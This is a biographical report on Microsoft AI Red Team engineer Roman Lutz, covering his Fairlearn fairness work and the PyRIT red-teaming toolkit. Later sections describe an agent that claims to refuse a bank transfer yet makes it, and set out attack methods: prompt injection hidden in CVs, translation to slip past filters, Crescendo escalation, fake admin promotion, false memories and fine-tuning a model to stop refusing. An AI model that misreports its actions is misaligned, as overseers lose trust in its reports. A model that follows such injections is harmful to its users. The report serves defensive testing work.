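# Roman Lutz: from Fairlearn maintainer to engineer on Microsoft's AI Red Team

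## Education and career, 2011 to 2026

Roman Lutz is a software engineer on Microsoft's AI Red Team, which looks for harmful or insecure behaviour in the company's generative AI products. He also helps run two open-source projects: Fairlearn, a toolkit for assessing fairness in machine learning, and PyRIT, a toolkit for testing generative AI systems. He has co-written papers about both.

Lutz's title is Responsible AI Engineer, according to PyData's *Roman Lutz* (2025), a speaker page for a conference in Seattle. Responsible AI is Microsoft's name for its work on making AI systems fair, safe, transparent and accountable. It includes questions that a security engineer would not ordinarily ask, such as whether a model makes more mistakes about women than about men.

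Lutz is also a maintainer of both toolkits. A maintainer has authority to publish an open-source project's releases and to review and accept changes, which anyone may propose. Microsoft's *Release process*, the instructions for PyRIT's maintainers, suggests that much of the job is checking. Before a release, maintainers confirm that the automated tests pass, choose the version number, delete functions that earlier releases had marked for removal and try out the finished package in a clean environment. They then upload it to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software. A new maintainer has to ask an existing one for permission to upload.

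AI red teaming means probing an AI system as an adversary or a careless user might, to find harmful or insecure behaviour before release. The practice is young, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which Lutz co-wrote, acknowledges many open questions about how to conduct it. Microsoft formed its AI Red Team in 2018 and describes it in *3 takeaways* (2025) as one of the first in the industry to cover both security and responsible AI.

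Lutz keeps a dated account of his studies and posts on his personal website. The outline below follows it.

| Dates | Place | Study or post |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2011 to summer 2014 | Ulm, Germany | BSc in computer science, University of Ulm |
| Autumn 2014 to spring 2015 | Amherst, Massachusetts | Graduate exchange student, University of Massachusetts Amherst |
| June to August 2015 | Eschborn, Germany | Systems engineering intern |
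| Autumn 2015 to spring 2016 | Amherst, Massachusetts | MS in computer science, University of Massachusetts Amherst |
| June 2016 to June 2017 | Cambridge, Massachusetts | Software engineer, Microsoft Office |
| July 2017 to August 2021 | Cambridge, then Bellevue, Washington | Engineer, Azure Machine Learning team, Microsoft |
| September to November 2021 | Tübingen, Germany | Graduate student, Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems |
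| December 2021 to November 2023 | Remote, Massachusetts | Responsible AI Engineer, Azure AI team, Microsoft |
| November 2023 onwards | Remote, Washington State | Responsible AI Engineer, AI Red Team, Microsoft |

### Studies in Ulm and Amherst

Lutz began studying mathematics at the University of Ulm, with a minor in computer science. After a year he swapped the two, and he graduated with honours in computer science. As a teaching assistant he explained the weekly assignments to a group of 20 students and graded their work.

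For his bachelor's thesis, Lutz implemented Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search, S. Ropke and D. Pisinger's method for hard optimisation problems, and looked for ways to improve it. The method removes a large part of a solution and rebuilds it, using several rules of thumb. Ordinary local search makes one small change at a time and keeps it if it helps, so it gets stuck where constraints are tight and small changes rarely help. The thesis won an award in 2015 from innoWake, a software modernisation company that Deloitte later bought.

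An exchange programme then took him to Amherst, where he wrote the first of three student papers. In *Fantasy Football Prediction*, Lutz (2015) tried to forecast quarterbacks' points in fantasy football, a game in which participants pick real players and score from their match statistics. He used small neural networks and support vector regression, a method that fits a function to the data and ignores errors below a set tolerance. He trained the models on 2,167 quarterback performances from the 2010 to 2013 seasons and tested them on 553 from 2014. Even the best predictions were off by more than six points on average, and he called the errors "still very high". He was puzzled that an automatic procedure for choosing inputs dropped touchdowns and kept only four items, including the player's age and years as a professional, yet gave slightly better predictions than the full set. He suspected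 that many of the inputs carried the same information.

The second paper, *NFL Play Prediction* (Teich, Lutz and Kassarnig, 2016), used 177,245 plays from six seasons of American professional football to predict how well a single play would turn out, with the aim of helping coaches choose one. Most of the difficulty lay in defining how well a play had gone. A team has four attempts, or downs, to gain the yards it needs, usually ten, and gets four more if it succeeds. Under a success-or-failure label, a nine-yard gain on first down gets the same score as a ten-yard loss. Counting yards is no better, because a 27-yard gain is worth little to a team that needs 28 on its last down.

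The three students, who contributed equally, therefore defined a measure that they called progress:

- A play that gains all the yards needed scores 1.
- A play that falls short on third or fourth down scores 0.
- A play that falls short on first down scores the fraction of the needed yards that it gained.
- A play that falls short on second down scores the square of that fraction.

Five yards out of ten score 0.5 on first down and 0.25 on second down, when fewer attempts remain. The students' best model missed the true progress score by 0.135 on average, compared with 5.2 yards when they predicted yards. Part of the improvement comes from capping progress at 1, which they did so that a 90-yard run would no longer count as an enormous miss. They could not test whether a coach who followed the predictions would do better, because the data include only the plays that coaches called.

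Lutz's third paper, *Security and Privacy in Future Internet Architectures* (2016), examined whether content-centric networking, a proposed redesign of the internet, would protect users from spying and censorship better than the present internet does. In this design, a computer asks for content by name instead of contacting a particular machine, and any router that has stored a copy can answer. Lutz saw two advantages. Publishers sign everything they send, so recipients can check where it came from, and requests don't carry the sender's address.

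The stored copies create a new weakness, however. An attacker who shares a router with the victim can request a file and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that somebody nearby has already requested it. Censors can also filter requests by name. Users could encrypt most of a name, but the part that identifies the publisher has to stay readable for the request to arrive, so a censor can still block that publisher. Lutz concluded that encrypted names help privacy but do not defeat censorship, and that many of the remedies give up some of the speed that made the design attractive. He collected and assessed attacks and countermeasures, many of them from other researchers, and ran no experiments. Of his three student papers, this is the only one in which he reasons from an attacker's side, as a red team does.

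The university address on these papers places him in Amherst in May 2015 and January 2016. This report relies on his own account for his two degrees, the honours, the thesis and its award, and the internship.

### Posts at Microsoft

Lutz joined Microsoft in June 2016, on the team that worked on the Share feature in Office applications. A year later he moved to Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's cloud service for building and running machine-learning models.

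Lutz's website lists the whole period from July 2017 to August 2021 under the heading "Responsible AI Engineer", which is misleading because his July 2017 entry describes other work. He wrote then that the team was building infrastructure and services from scratch, with tools such as Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines. He first described responsible AI as his job in a November 2019 entry. He wrote that he had been doing it "for a little while now", that Fairlearn had taken up much of his time in recent months, and that he could finally point to the tools publicly because Microsoft had just announced them at its Ignite conference.

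He probably listed all his time on the team under one heading, using the title he held at the end. If so, his work changed at some point between July 2017 and November 2019, and the wording of the later entry suggests 2019. Taking the heading literally would then credit him with up to two years too many in the field.

Lutz lists three months as a graduate student at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany, but names no project, supervisor or degree. He may have been on leave from Microsoft, though he does not say so. That would fit his statement in May 2024 that he had been at the company for about eight years, which counts from June 2016 without a break.

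He returned to Microsoft's Azure AI team in December 2021. That month, the company released the Responsible AI dashboard, a set of tools he had helped build for examining models. He stayed until November 2023, when he joined the AI Red Team. His website is the only source for the dates of all his posts before the Red Team.

### How he came to responsible AI

Lutz was interested in biased models before they were part of his job. In May 2017, while still on the Office team, he took part in a workshop called Hacking Bias in ML at the Microsoft research and development centre where he worked. His group looked for gender bias in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. A program learns these numbers from a large body of text, giving similar numbers to words used in similar ways, so biases in the text carry over into the embeddings. The group found that "smart" was associated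 more with men and "lovely" more with women, and it built a small tool to let others explore such associations.

In March 2018, by then on the Azure Machine Learning team, he entered the Breaking the Mold Hackathon for Inclusion, organised by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Microsoft provided the venue and encouraged him to go. His team won third prize, and in the entry on his website he urged readers to think about bias in machine learning as the technology spread. In November 2019 he led a session of a fortnightly responsible AI reading group at Microsoft.

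He later gave much the same account in Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, a podcast episode recorded on 27 August 2025. He introduced himself as "just a software engineer" by background who had "stumbled into" responsible AI through hackathons on bias in machine learning. The dates on his website fit that account, since both events came well before his first entry about Fairlearn, but they do not show that the hackathons got him the job. He also mentioned Microsoft's growing attention to the subject. His part in both events, including the third prize, is self-reported.

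Outside his work on the two toolkits, he has assembled a collection of news articles, books and papers on responsible AI cases so that people could learn from past failures. His profile on the code-sharing site GitHub features the collection.

### His current post

On the podcast, Lutz described himself as an engineer on the tooling side of the AI Red Team. He appeared with Tori Westerhoff, who leads the team's operations. Her testers examine high-risk generative AI from across the company for ordinary security flaws and dangerous capabilities, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. Lutz studies their work and automates the tedious parts, and he said he spends most of his day on PyRIT.

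Two other sources support the affiliation. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025), an October study of AI agents that operate a desktop computer, lists Lutz under the Microsoft AI Red Team and gives his Microsoft address as one of three for correspondence. PyData's programme for his talk on 7 November 2025 names the same team and gives his title as Responsible AI Engineer. The paper is the better check because speakers often write their own biographies. His website still marks the post as "present", but its newest entry is about that November talk.

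The last firm evidence of Lutz's post at Microsoft dates from November 2025. ML Anthology's *Lutz, Roman*, an index of machine-learning publications, lists the study of desktop agents at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, but the affiliation printed on the paper dates from its October 2025 preprint. In *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (20 May 2026), which announced two safety tools for developers, one of which builds on PyRIT, Microsoft thanked Lutz and seven other people for their comments. The acknowledgement is consistent with his still working on PyRIT at Microsoft, but it doesn't give his title or team.

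## Measuring fairness: Fairlearn and the Responsible AI dashboard

Fairlearn, the older of the two toolkits Lutz helps maintain, is an open-source Python library with guides for assessing and reducing unfairness in machine-learning systems. A data scientist can use it to check whether a model treats some groups of people worse than others, and to train or adjust a model to narrow the gap.

*Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023), a paper that Lutz co-wrote, describes the two kinds of harm that the library mostly deals with. An allocation harm occurs when a system distributes opportunities or resources unfairly, for example by recommending Black patients for extra care less often than white patients of similar health. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for one group, for example by making more errors on photographs of darker-skinned women than on those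 of lighter-skinned men. The library can reduce two other harms, stereotyping and derogatory output, only indirectly, according to Microsoft's *Fairlearn* (2020), the white paper that introduced it.

### Selection rates and error rates

Fairlearn's main tool for assessment, MetricFrame, calculates any chosen measure separately for each group. The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable prediction. Suppose a lender's model approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B, giving selection rates of 0.60 and 0.40. The demographic parity difference is the highest selection rate minus the lowest, here 0.20. The demographic parity ratio is the lowest divided by the highest, here about 0.67. If the model approved both groups at the same rate, the difference would be 0 and the ratio 1.

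A ratio of 0.67 is not enough to declare the model unfair under the "four-fifths rule". That rule comes from US employment law, where a ratio below 0.8 counts as initial evidence of discrimination. *Common fairness metrics*, a chapter of Fairlearn's user guide, warns that the threshold has no validity outside that setting and that passing it does not make a model fair.

Groups can also have equal selection rates but unequal error rates. Suppose the lender adjusts the model to approve 50 of 100 applicants in each group, and 60 in each group would repay.

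| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, out of 100 applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Approved, out of 60 who would repay | 48 (80%) | 36 (60%) |
| Approved, out of 40 who would not repay | 2 (5%) | 14 (35%) |

The demographic parity difference is now 0, but the model turns down reliable applicants twice as often in group B as in group A. It also lends to more people in group B who will default. The lender would later see 28% of group B's borrowers default, against 4% of group A's, and might wrongly conclude that group B is a bad risk.

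The equalized odds difference detects this. It compares the groups' true positive rates (here, the share of repayers whom the model approves) and false positive rates (the share of non-repayers whom it approves). The gaps are 0.20 and 0.30, and the equalized odds difference is the larger, 0.30.

The two measures can conflict. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, a model that predicted perfectly would have an equalized odds difference of 0 and a demographic parity difference of 0.20. More generally, a group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the share who would repay and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR but different values of p, their selection rates match only when TPR equals FPR. Such a model approves applicants who would repay and applicants who wouldn't at the same rate, so it doesn't help a lender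 tell them apart.

Which measure to use therefore depends on what the user believes about the data. Demographic parity makes sense if the records misrepresent people or accurately reflect an unjust situation. Using equalized odds means treating the recorded outcomes as a good guide to what matters.

Whether a process looks fair can also depend on how finely the data is divided. Fairlearn gives the example of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Men were more likely to get in overall, but women had tended to apply to more competitive departments. Only four of 85 departments showed bias against women, and six showed bias against men. But the more small groups a user compares, the more likely one is to look unfair by chance.

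### Training a model under a fairness constraint

Fairlearn began as the code for an algorithm from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018), which seeks the most accurate classifier whose fairness gap stays within a set limit. The algorithm reduces this problem to a series of ordinary training problems, hence the name "reductions". With a single constraint, the quantity to balance is error + λ × (gap − limit), where λ sets the penalty for exceeding the limit. If a model approves too few people in group B, the algorithm raises λ. That increases the penalty for rejecting applicants from group B and for approving applicants from group A, and a standard learning method trains a new model on the reweighted data. This resembles a game in which one player picks models to lower the total and the other adjusts λ to raise it. The algorithm stops when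 neither player could gain much by changing its choice, which according to Microsoft takes 10 to 20 rounds. The result is a weighted mixture of models, and for each applicant the system draws one at random and uses its answer.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four data sets covering income, reoffending, bar exam results and Dutch occupations. It generally matched or beat three earlier methods. Almost all the methods narrowed the gaps substantially with little loss of accuracy, though the loss was larger on the Dutch data.

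The reductions method produces a classifier that does not need an applicant's group as an input. Another Fairlearn method, which sets a separate approval threshold for each group, requires that information, which the law forbids using in some fields. But the reductions method can give two identical applicants different answers, because the classifier picks a model at random. The researchers also offered a way to search for a single model, though that model may be less accurate or slightly exceed the limit. Their method handles one definition of fairness well, but they left open the trade-off between several definitions.

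### From research code to community project

Miro Dudík of Microsoft Research, one of the algorithm's inventors, started Fairlearn in 2018. According to Fairlearn's *About Us*, he and his co-author Hanna Wallach then tried to bring the research into industry and found that few practitioners needed it as it stood, because reducing unfairness in a yes-or-no classifier was a relatively rare task. More often, practitioners needed to find out whether their model had a fairness problem, so assessment became a central part of the toolkit.

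The project grew quickly in the second half of 2019, when contributors from Azure Machine Learning and Microsoft Research joined. Lutz was among the Azure engineers. The release history on the *fairlearn* page of piwheels, a package index, fits this account. One version came out in June 2018, the next in November 2019, and several more within months. An early copy of Fairlearn's front page on GitHub lists Lutz as one of five maintainers.

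Microsoft published the white paper in May 2020. Weerts and colleagues list nine authors for it, including Lutz, but according to a footnote in the white paper, four others wrote it, drawing on material from Fairlearn's contributors. Lutz's credit probably reflects his work on the software more than on the text. The 2023 paper, in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, has six authors, who were the project's maintainers at the time. The names after Weerts are in alphabetical order, so Lutz's position doesn't indicate how much he contributed.

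In 2021 Fairlearn moved from Microsoft's control to independent governance, though Lutz noted in August 2023 that half the maintainers, including himself, worked at the company. As of July 2026 he was still one of the project's nine listed maintainers. He may now be less active, as he is not among the many people credited by name with changes in the notes for the two releases in late 2024, about a year after he joined the AI Red Team.

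### What Lutz did on the project

Lutz published three Fairlearn releases in April, May and July 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of fairlearn*, a third-party copy of the release notes. He did not necessarily write the changes in those releases. The July release, version 0.7.0, removed Fairlearn's interactive dashboard, which the white paper had presented as one of the toolkit's two components. Users could plot results from MetricFrame instead.

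Notes from Fairlearn's weekly community calls between July 2021 and June 2022 give an idea of his everyday work. He followed up with contributors whose changes had stalled, agreed to sort through old issues that newcomers might find too large, and reviewed an article on a flawed data set of Boston house prices. He was still taking on such tasks in October 2021, when he was a graduate student in Tübingen.

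In January 2022 he supervised two "micro-interns" who were documenting the data sets that came with Fairlearn. They were starting to realise that the project probably should not use these data sets at all, but wanted at least to record the risks. One of the data sets, Adult, is a standard test in which a model predicts people's incomes, and Agarwal and colleagues had used it too. In 2024 another maintainer, Allie Saizan, replaced it with hospital records in the getting-started guide.

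Ecosyste.ms' *fairlearn* attributes 208 of the project's 940 commits, or recorded sets of changes, to Lutz under two email addresses. Only Richard Edgar has more, with 292. These counts give only a rough idea of Lutz's share of the work, because a commit can be a corrected typo or a new algorithm, and reviews and help for newcomers aren't counted. The figures for pull requests, or proposed code changes, are even less reliable. The site lists 342 pull requests, 22 of them by Lutz, and 219 issues. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single sequence, and Fairlearn's had passed 1,400 by the end of 2024, so most are missing.

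### Why no toolkit can guarantee fairness

Weerts and colleagues, including Lutz, call fairness a sociotechnical challenge, meaning that it depends on people, institutions and context as well as software. They argue that because unfairness has many sources, nobody can fully "de-bias" a system or guarantee that it is fair. A toolkit can help people see who might be harmed and weigh remedies, and sometimes the right remedy is to argue against deploying the system.

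Lutz was thinking along these lines by November 2019, when he led a discussion of *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, by Andrew Selbst and four colleagues, in his reading group at Microsoft. To build a model, engineers reduce a situation to inputs, outputs and the relationship between them. Selbst and colleagues described five "abstraction traps" that await those who leave out the social context. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, another chapter of the user guide, explains them with examples:

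- **Solutionism:** assuming that the best answer involves technology. Measuring internet speeds in a rural area may do little for people who also lack schools and health services.
- **Ripple effect:** overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour of people around it. Once a bank has an algorithm, loan officers may talk less to clients and colleagues.
- **Formalism:** treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. When demographic parity and equalized odds conflict, people disagree about what is fair, and mathematics cannot settle that.
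- **Portability:** reusing a model where it does not belong. A system for screening nursing applicants may fail in information technology, where the skills and the mix of men and women differ.
- **Framing:** drawing the boundary of the problem too tightly. A model that predicts reoffending may leave out the biases of the police and judges whose decisions surround it.

Lutz urged "everyone" to read the paper and suggested that the traps might belong on a mandatory checklist before releasing a model. The user guide's explanation came later; contributors were still reviewing a draft in the summer of 2021, and the call notes do not identify Lutz as its author.

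In August 2023, Lutz wrote that the Python library had been Fairlearn's main focus at the time of the white paper, but that educational material now came first because fairness is sociotechnical. The release notes partly support this. Versions 0.9.0 and 0.10.0, both from 2023, added worked examples on credit decisions and mental health care, while version 0.12.0, from December 2024, was mostly about compatibility with another Python library. But release notes mainly record software changes, so they probably leave out some of the teaching work.

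### The objection that toolkits make ethics technical

Good teaching material may not be enough if a toolkit's design suggests that fairness is a job for programmers. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) examined 27 AI ethics toolkits, including Fairlearn, from a pool of 57 candidates. They studied what the documentation implied about who should do the work and how. Many toolkits called for a broad range of people to take part, but most offered technical tasks for individual developers and data scientists. The toolkits gave little guidance on involving people whom a system might harm, or on what an employee should do if managers have other priorities.

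Wong and colleagues cited Fairlearn as an example of this mismatch because the project described fairness as sociotechnical but concentrated on work with models. They also counted it among the few toolkits whose developers acknowledged the limits of purely technical solutions. Michael Madaio, the study's second author, was also a Fairlearn maintainer and a co-author of the 2023 paper.

In that paper, Weerts and colleagues agree that tools alone are insufficient, though they do not reply to the study directly. They describe a community effort to set out what practitioners should know. They put the resulting lessons into the user guide and the code's reference pages, so that a programmer who looks up a metric also reads about its social assumptions. They try to base each example on a realistic use and on harm to real people.

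This partly answers the objection. Wong and colleagues collected their toolkits in May and June 2021, before some of the material existed, including the finished guide to the traps. But the lessons are still mainly for data scientists, and on a call in May 2022 contributors said that the pages on metrics suited technical readers better than social scientists. The criticism about power at work is harder to answer. The 2023 paper acknowledges that a practitioner may have to oppose a deployment, but gives no advice on how to win that argument.

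### The Responsible AI dashboard

The Responsible AI dashboard, which Microsoft released in December 2021, combines several tools in a visual interface. One of them, error analysis, helps users find the kinds of cases in which a model fails most often. These may include groups that no one had thought to check, so error analysis can complement comparisons between groups chosen in advance.

Lutz called himself "one of the key contributors on the engineering side" and said he was proud of the release, but he did not say which parts he built. He had returned to Microsoft from Tübingen only that month, so he probably did much of the work before he left in August. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / romanlutz issue stats* counts 29 pull requests by him in the Responsible AI Toolbox, the public repository that holds the dashboard's code. This supports his claim to have worked on the dashboard, though the site's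 counts are incomplete here too and do not show how important each change was.

Lutz was especially excited that the team had built the dashboard in the open on GitHub, where anyone could see what went into it, request features or fix bugs. He treated the first version as a starting point and asked users for feedback. He was also pleased that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, had tweeted about the release.

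## Automating red teaming: how PyRIT works and what Lutz does on it

Red teamers use PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, to send test prompts to an AI system, judge the replies and keep a record of each conversation. Lutz's colleagues started the project before he joined the team.

### What the operators test

Westerhoff's operators test models, features and whole products before release, when developers can still fix the problems they find. They often test for prompt injection, in which text given to a model overrides its developers' instructions. In a direct injection, the user types that text into the chat. In an indirect injection, someone hides it in an email, spreadsheet or web page that the model reads while doing a task. An example on PyRIT's website uses CVs with hidden instructions for an AI recruiter. Lutz told Talk Python that his team had debated what to do if a job applicant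 tried this, and that he had argued for at least talking to the person.

The operators also check whether an agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks, can take damaging actions without a person's approval. Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one safe reply is weak evidence that the next will be safe. Their weak points are also hard to predict, and operators have found them through encoded text, social engineering and prompts in other languages. In July 2026 Microsoft was seeking more outside expertise through its External Red Team Alliance, which works with universities, researchers and regional experts, according to *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026).

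This work takes many prompts. Lutz said that PyRIT started as a way to spare operators from copying them out of spreadsheets. Engineers put the prompts in a database, he said, and sent them all again with one command. Counterfit, an automation tool Microsoft released in 2021, dealt with older kinds of machine learning. When Microsoft (2024) announced PyRIT, it explained that generative AI had changed both the underlying principles and the threats.

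PyRIT is particularly useful at the start of a job. Operators guess where an unfamiliar system might be weak, perhaps because it resembles one they have tested before, and try thousands of prompts. They then test by hand the areas that seem weak. If someone discovers a new technique while doing this, the engineers may add it to PyRIT. Automation also reduces the number of disturbing replies people have to read, although Westerhoff said her team was still closely involved in judging them.

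### One test from start to finish

Suppose a shop has a chatbot that should answer questions only about orders, and a red teamer wants to know whether a customer could draw it into a discussion of religion. With PyRIT, the test would go roughly like this:

1. The red teamer states the objective, which is to get the chatbot to discuss religion.
2. An adversarial model, a language model set up to attack other systems, writes a message intended to achieve the objective. The red teamer can suggest a strategy. Lutz said that vague instructions tend to produce attacks that miss the point.
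3. A converter may transform the message, for example by translating it. A filter designed mainly for English may then fail to recognise it.
4. PyRIT sends the message to the target, in this case the chatbot.
5. A scorer judges whether the reply meets the objective.
6. PyRIT stores the conversation and the score. It keeps the message both before and after conversion, so that nobody has to decode it later.
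7. If the attempt failed, the adversarial model receives feedback and writes another message. The test ends when an attempt succeeds or reaches a set limit.

Early versions of PyRIT did not distinguish the objective from the prompt. Version 0.10.0 separated them because many prompts can serve one objective, according to the project's release notes (Microsoft, *Releases*). The separation also helps with scoring, because an indirect message to the chatbot might never mention religion, and a scorer given only that message could not determine what counted as success.

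Lutz called scoring arguably one of the hardest problems in automated red teaming. PyRIT can combine several scorers. For the shop's chatbot, it might record a success only if one scorer detects no refusal and another detects discussion of religion.

Most current models refuse to help with attacks. To get an adversarial model that will, the AI Red Team fine-tunes a recent model, training it further on chosen examples until it stops refusing. A model used as a scorer may also refuse to process a harmful reply that it is supposed to flag.

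People can take over at two points. A human-in-the-loop converter shows the proposed message to the red teamer, who can send it, edit it or write another. A human-in-the-loop scorer lets the red teamer judge the reply. Users can also send a prepared set of prompts without using an adversarial model. For longer conversations, PyRIT includes strategies such as Crescendo, which starts with harmless messages and moves gradually towards the objective.

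Microsoft also used PyRIT while training Phi-3, a family of small language models, in what it called a "break-fix" cycle. Red teamers looked for harmful answers, developers trained the model to avoid them, and the red teamers tried again. Each round of attacks therefore supplied material for the next round of training, which a check just before release would not do. On the podcast, the AI Red Team's guests said they were involved "a little bit" in the safety of the Phi models.

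### Testing the product as customers meet it

Lutz prefers to test a complete product through the interface customers use. The simplest reason he gave is that the product may be connected to the wrong model. If the product team names one model but the web application still uses an older version, a red teamer who tests the named model directly isn't testing the one customers use.

A broader reason is that a product surrounds its model with instructions, filters, documents and tools, any of which can introduce or remove a weakness. For example, a model that behaves well alone may follow a malicious instruction once it can read a user's email.

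Testing whole products is harder than testing models. Many providers accept OpenAI's request format, so a single PyRIT component can reach models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others. Websites have no common format, so PyRIT uses Playwright, a program that controls a web browser, to type into the page and read the answer. Version 0.10.0 added a component that does this for Microsoft's Copilot assistants. Login pages often interfere with this, and Lutz acknowledged that there was still "a lot to automate".

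A cooperative product team can give the red teamer access to the service behind the web page, which is easier to automate than the page itself and still covers more than the model alone. But many red teams work separately from product teams and can't count on this help.

Lutz's approach is the right one for finding out whether customers could be harmed, but it is less useful for finding the cause. When a whole product fails, developers may still have to test the model, the filters and the tools separately to learn which to repair.

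### Publishing the toolkit but not the attack model

Microsoft publishes PyRIT under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code, but it does not publish the fine-tuned model that its own team uses to write attacks. Lutz said that this model was useful only to red teamers and that sharing it would be "counter to keeping everybody safe".

Attackers can also use the published code, including techniques they might not have found themselves. Westerhoff said that many of PyRIT's converters began as techniques her operators had worked out by hand.

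Keeping the model private only partly addresses the problem, because a determined attacker can find a substitute. Lutz pointed out that all the major AI platforms sell fine-tuning, although they intend it for ordinary business uses. Rubin Lake's consultancy review, *PyRIT Assess*, notes that users can also connect PyRIT to uncensored models from elsewhere.

The restriction also hinders honest users. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports in its study *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) that many established models refuse to write attack prompts and that outside testers must keep finding ways around this. A small company that downloads PyRIT gets the same converters as Microsoft's operators but has to find its own model to write the attacks.

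SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Releases Red Teaming Tool for Generative AI* reported that Microsoft justified publishing the code by arguing that sharing red-teaming resources "raises all boats". Automation probably helps defenders more than attackers, because a company has to check many techniques before it releases a product, while an attacker needs only one that works. Techniques also go out of date. Westerhoff said that a once-famous trick, telling the model a story about a grandmother, is now very hard to get to work.

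Attackers would also have other tools if PyRIT disappeared. In November 2026, two open-source alternatives, Promptfoo and garak, had about 27,000 and 10,000 stars on GitHub, compared with 4,800 for PyRIT, according to Agent Security Index's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* (2026). Stars roughly measure popularity, but they don't show who uses a tool or why.

The case for publishing the code is stronger, especially when developers can test for a technique and block it before release. Withholding the model makes casual misuse harder, but it will not stop a skilled attacker and it leaves some defenders with poorer tests, so the case for it is weaker than Lutz's remark suggests.

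### Who built PyRIT

PyRIT began in 2022 as a set of scripts that the AI Red Team wrote for its own use, and Gary Lopez Munoz usually gets the credit for creating it. Lutz joined the team in November 2023, after the project had started, but he could have helped prepare it for publication. According to Ecosyste.ms, the public repository dates from 12 December 2023 and the first release from 21 February 2024.

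A 2024 paper, with Lopez Munoz as first author and Lutz as third, introduced PyRIT to other researchers. The paper describes PyRIT as a toolkit that works with any model or platform and has parts that users can recombine and extend.

The release notes for the release candidate, or trial version, of PyRIT 0.10.0 credit Lutz with at least 15 changes. The most substantial was a new target for OpenAI's "responses" interface, through which a model can call tools as well as write text. It was the only change labelled as a new feature. The others were repairs, maintenance and documentation. For instance, he made the command-line scanner accept inputs other than text and fixed a broken attack pipeline.

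Much of his work concerns integration tests, which check that PyRIT still works with the outside services and data it depends on. He built the infrastructure for these tests, according to an early 2025 entry in Microsoft's *Releases*. Later he made sure that every data set had an integration test and repaired a data set of medical questions. These tests matter because PyRIT connects to many companies' services, and any of those companies can change something without warning.

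Lutz also appears to have published versions 0.8.0 and 0.8.1. According to the notes, he updated the main code after each one, which is the step directly after publication in Microsoft's instructions. Another maintainer, nina-msft, did this after a later release.

The largest change of this period was a rewrite of PyRIT's attack code for version 0.10.0. Other people led it, and a contributor with the username bashirpartovi did much of the work. As with Fairlearn, the kinds of changes people made are a better guide to their contributions than the number. Lutz added some features and did a great deal of the work that keeps a shared project usable.

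He also encourages others to contribute to PyRIT, and told Talk Python that he got up every day for outside contributions. Converters are probably the most popular kind of contribution because they are easy to add. His session at PyData Seattle in November 2025 introduced beginners to AI red teaming and showed them how to use PyRIT, because many teams lacked the tools or guidance to get started, according to the abstract (PyData, 2025).

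### A proper interface and a stable version

In August 2025, Lutz said a properly built user interface would be the most promising improvement to PyRIT. He thought security experts could manage without one, though it would speed up their work too. He was more concerned about testers from other fields, such as a psychology graduate who had barely used Python.

By May 2026 PyRIT had such an interface, called CoPyRIT. The project's website, Microsoft's *PyRIT*, described it as a graphical tool for questioning AI systems directly, tracking findings and working with colleagues. This closely matches what Lutz had hoped for, though it is unclear how much of it he built.

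The project also moved on GitHub, from the organisation for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to the company's main one. The old repository closed on 27 March 2026, according to AI Era's *PyRIT*, an anonymous wiki. Version 1.0.0 followed on 24 July and version 1.1.0 on 4 September, according to Rubin Lake. Microsoft's release instructions define 1.0.0 as the first stable version. Before then, anything could change from one release to the next.

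To gain this stability, users had to convert their existing scripts and results, because version 1.0.0 renamed central concepts, removed support for older code and changed how PyRIT stores conversations. Rubin Lake advised companies to try the toolkit on a single application first, partly because the new version was only a few months old.

PyRIT's latest version was still 1.1.0 on 9 November, but by 4 December Microsoft's PyPI page for the package offered 1.2.1. On that page, Microsoft asks researchers who use PyRIT to cite a newer paper, *PyRIT: Democratizing AI Red Teaming Through Open-Source Tooling*, which covers the toolkit's design principles and the team's experience with it.

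With a graphical interface, operators don't have to write Python, but they still have to know what to test. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) contrasts PyRIT and garak, which operators have to configure, with Dreadnode's agent, which takes objectives in plain language and assembles the attacks itself. The paper promotes Dreadnode's product, so it may exaggerate how laborious the older tools are. But the Cloud Security Alliance, which was not promoting a competing tool, also found that PyRIT was hard for beginners and required experts to choose attacks and interpret results.

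### Gaps in testing agents

The Alliance's main concern was how well PyRIT tests agents. Working with the OWASP AI Exchange, a community project on AI security, it connected PyRIT to GPT-4 and to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and considered attacks that agents might face. In one kind, an attacker persuades an agent that it has been promoted and may now use an administrator's powers. In another, the attacker plants a false memory. The study, released on 15 June 2026, estimated how much of each area PyRIT covered:

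| Area | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|
| Sending prompts, scoring, logging and reporting | 95% or more |
| Use in automated software checks | 90% |
| Testing what an agent writes when attacked | 80% |
| Testing what an agent does when attacked | 40% |
| Built-in reports and charts | 30% |

These figures are rough, and reporting appears in both the highest and the lowest category. The gap between what an agent writes and what it does is more important. If a bank's agent replies that it has refused a transfer but makes it anyway, PyRIT would store the reply but would not detect the transfer without a connection to the bank's systems.

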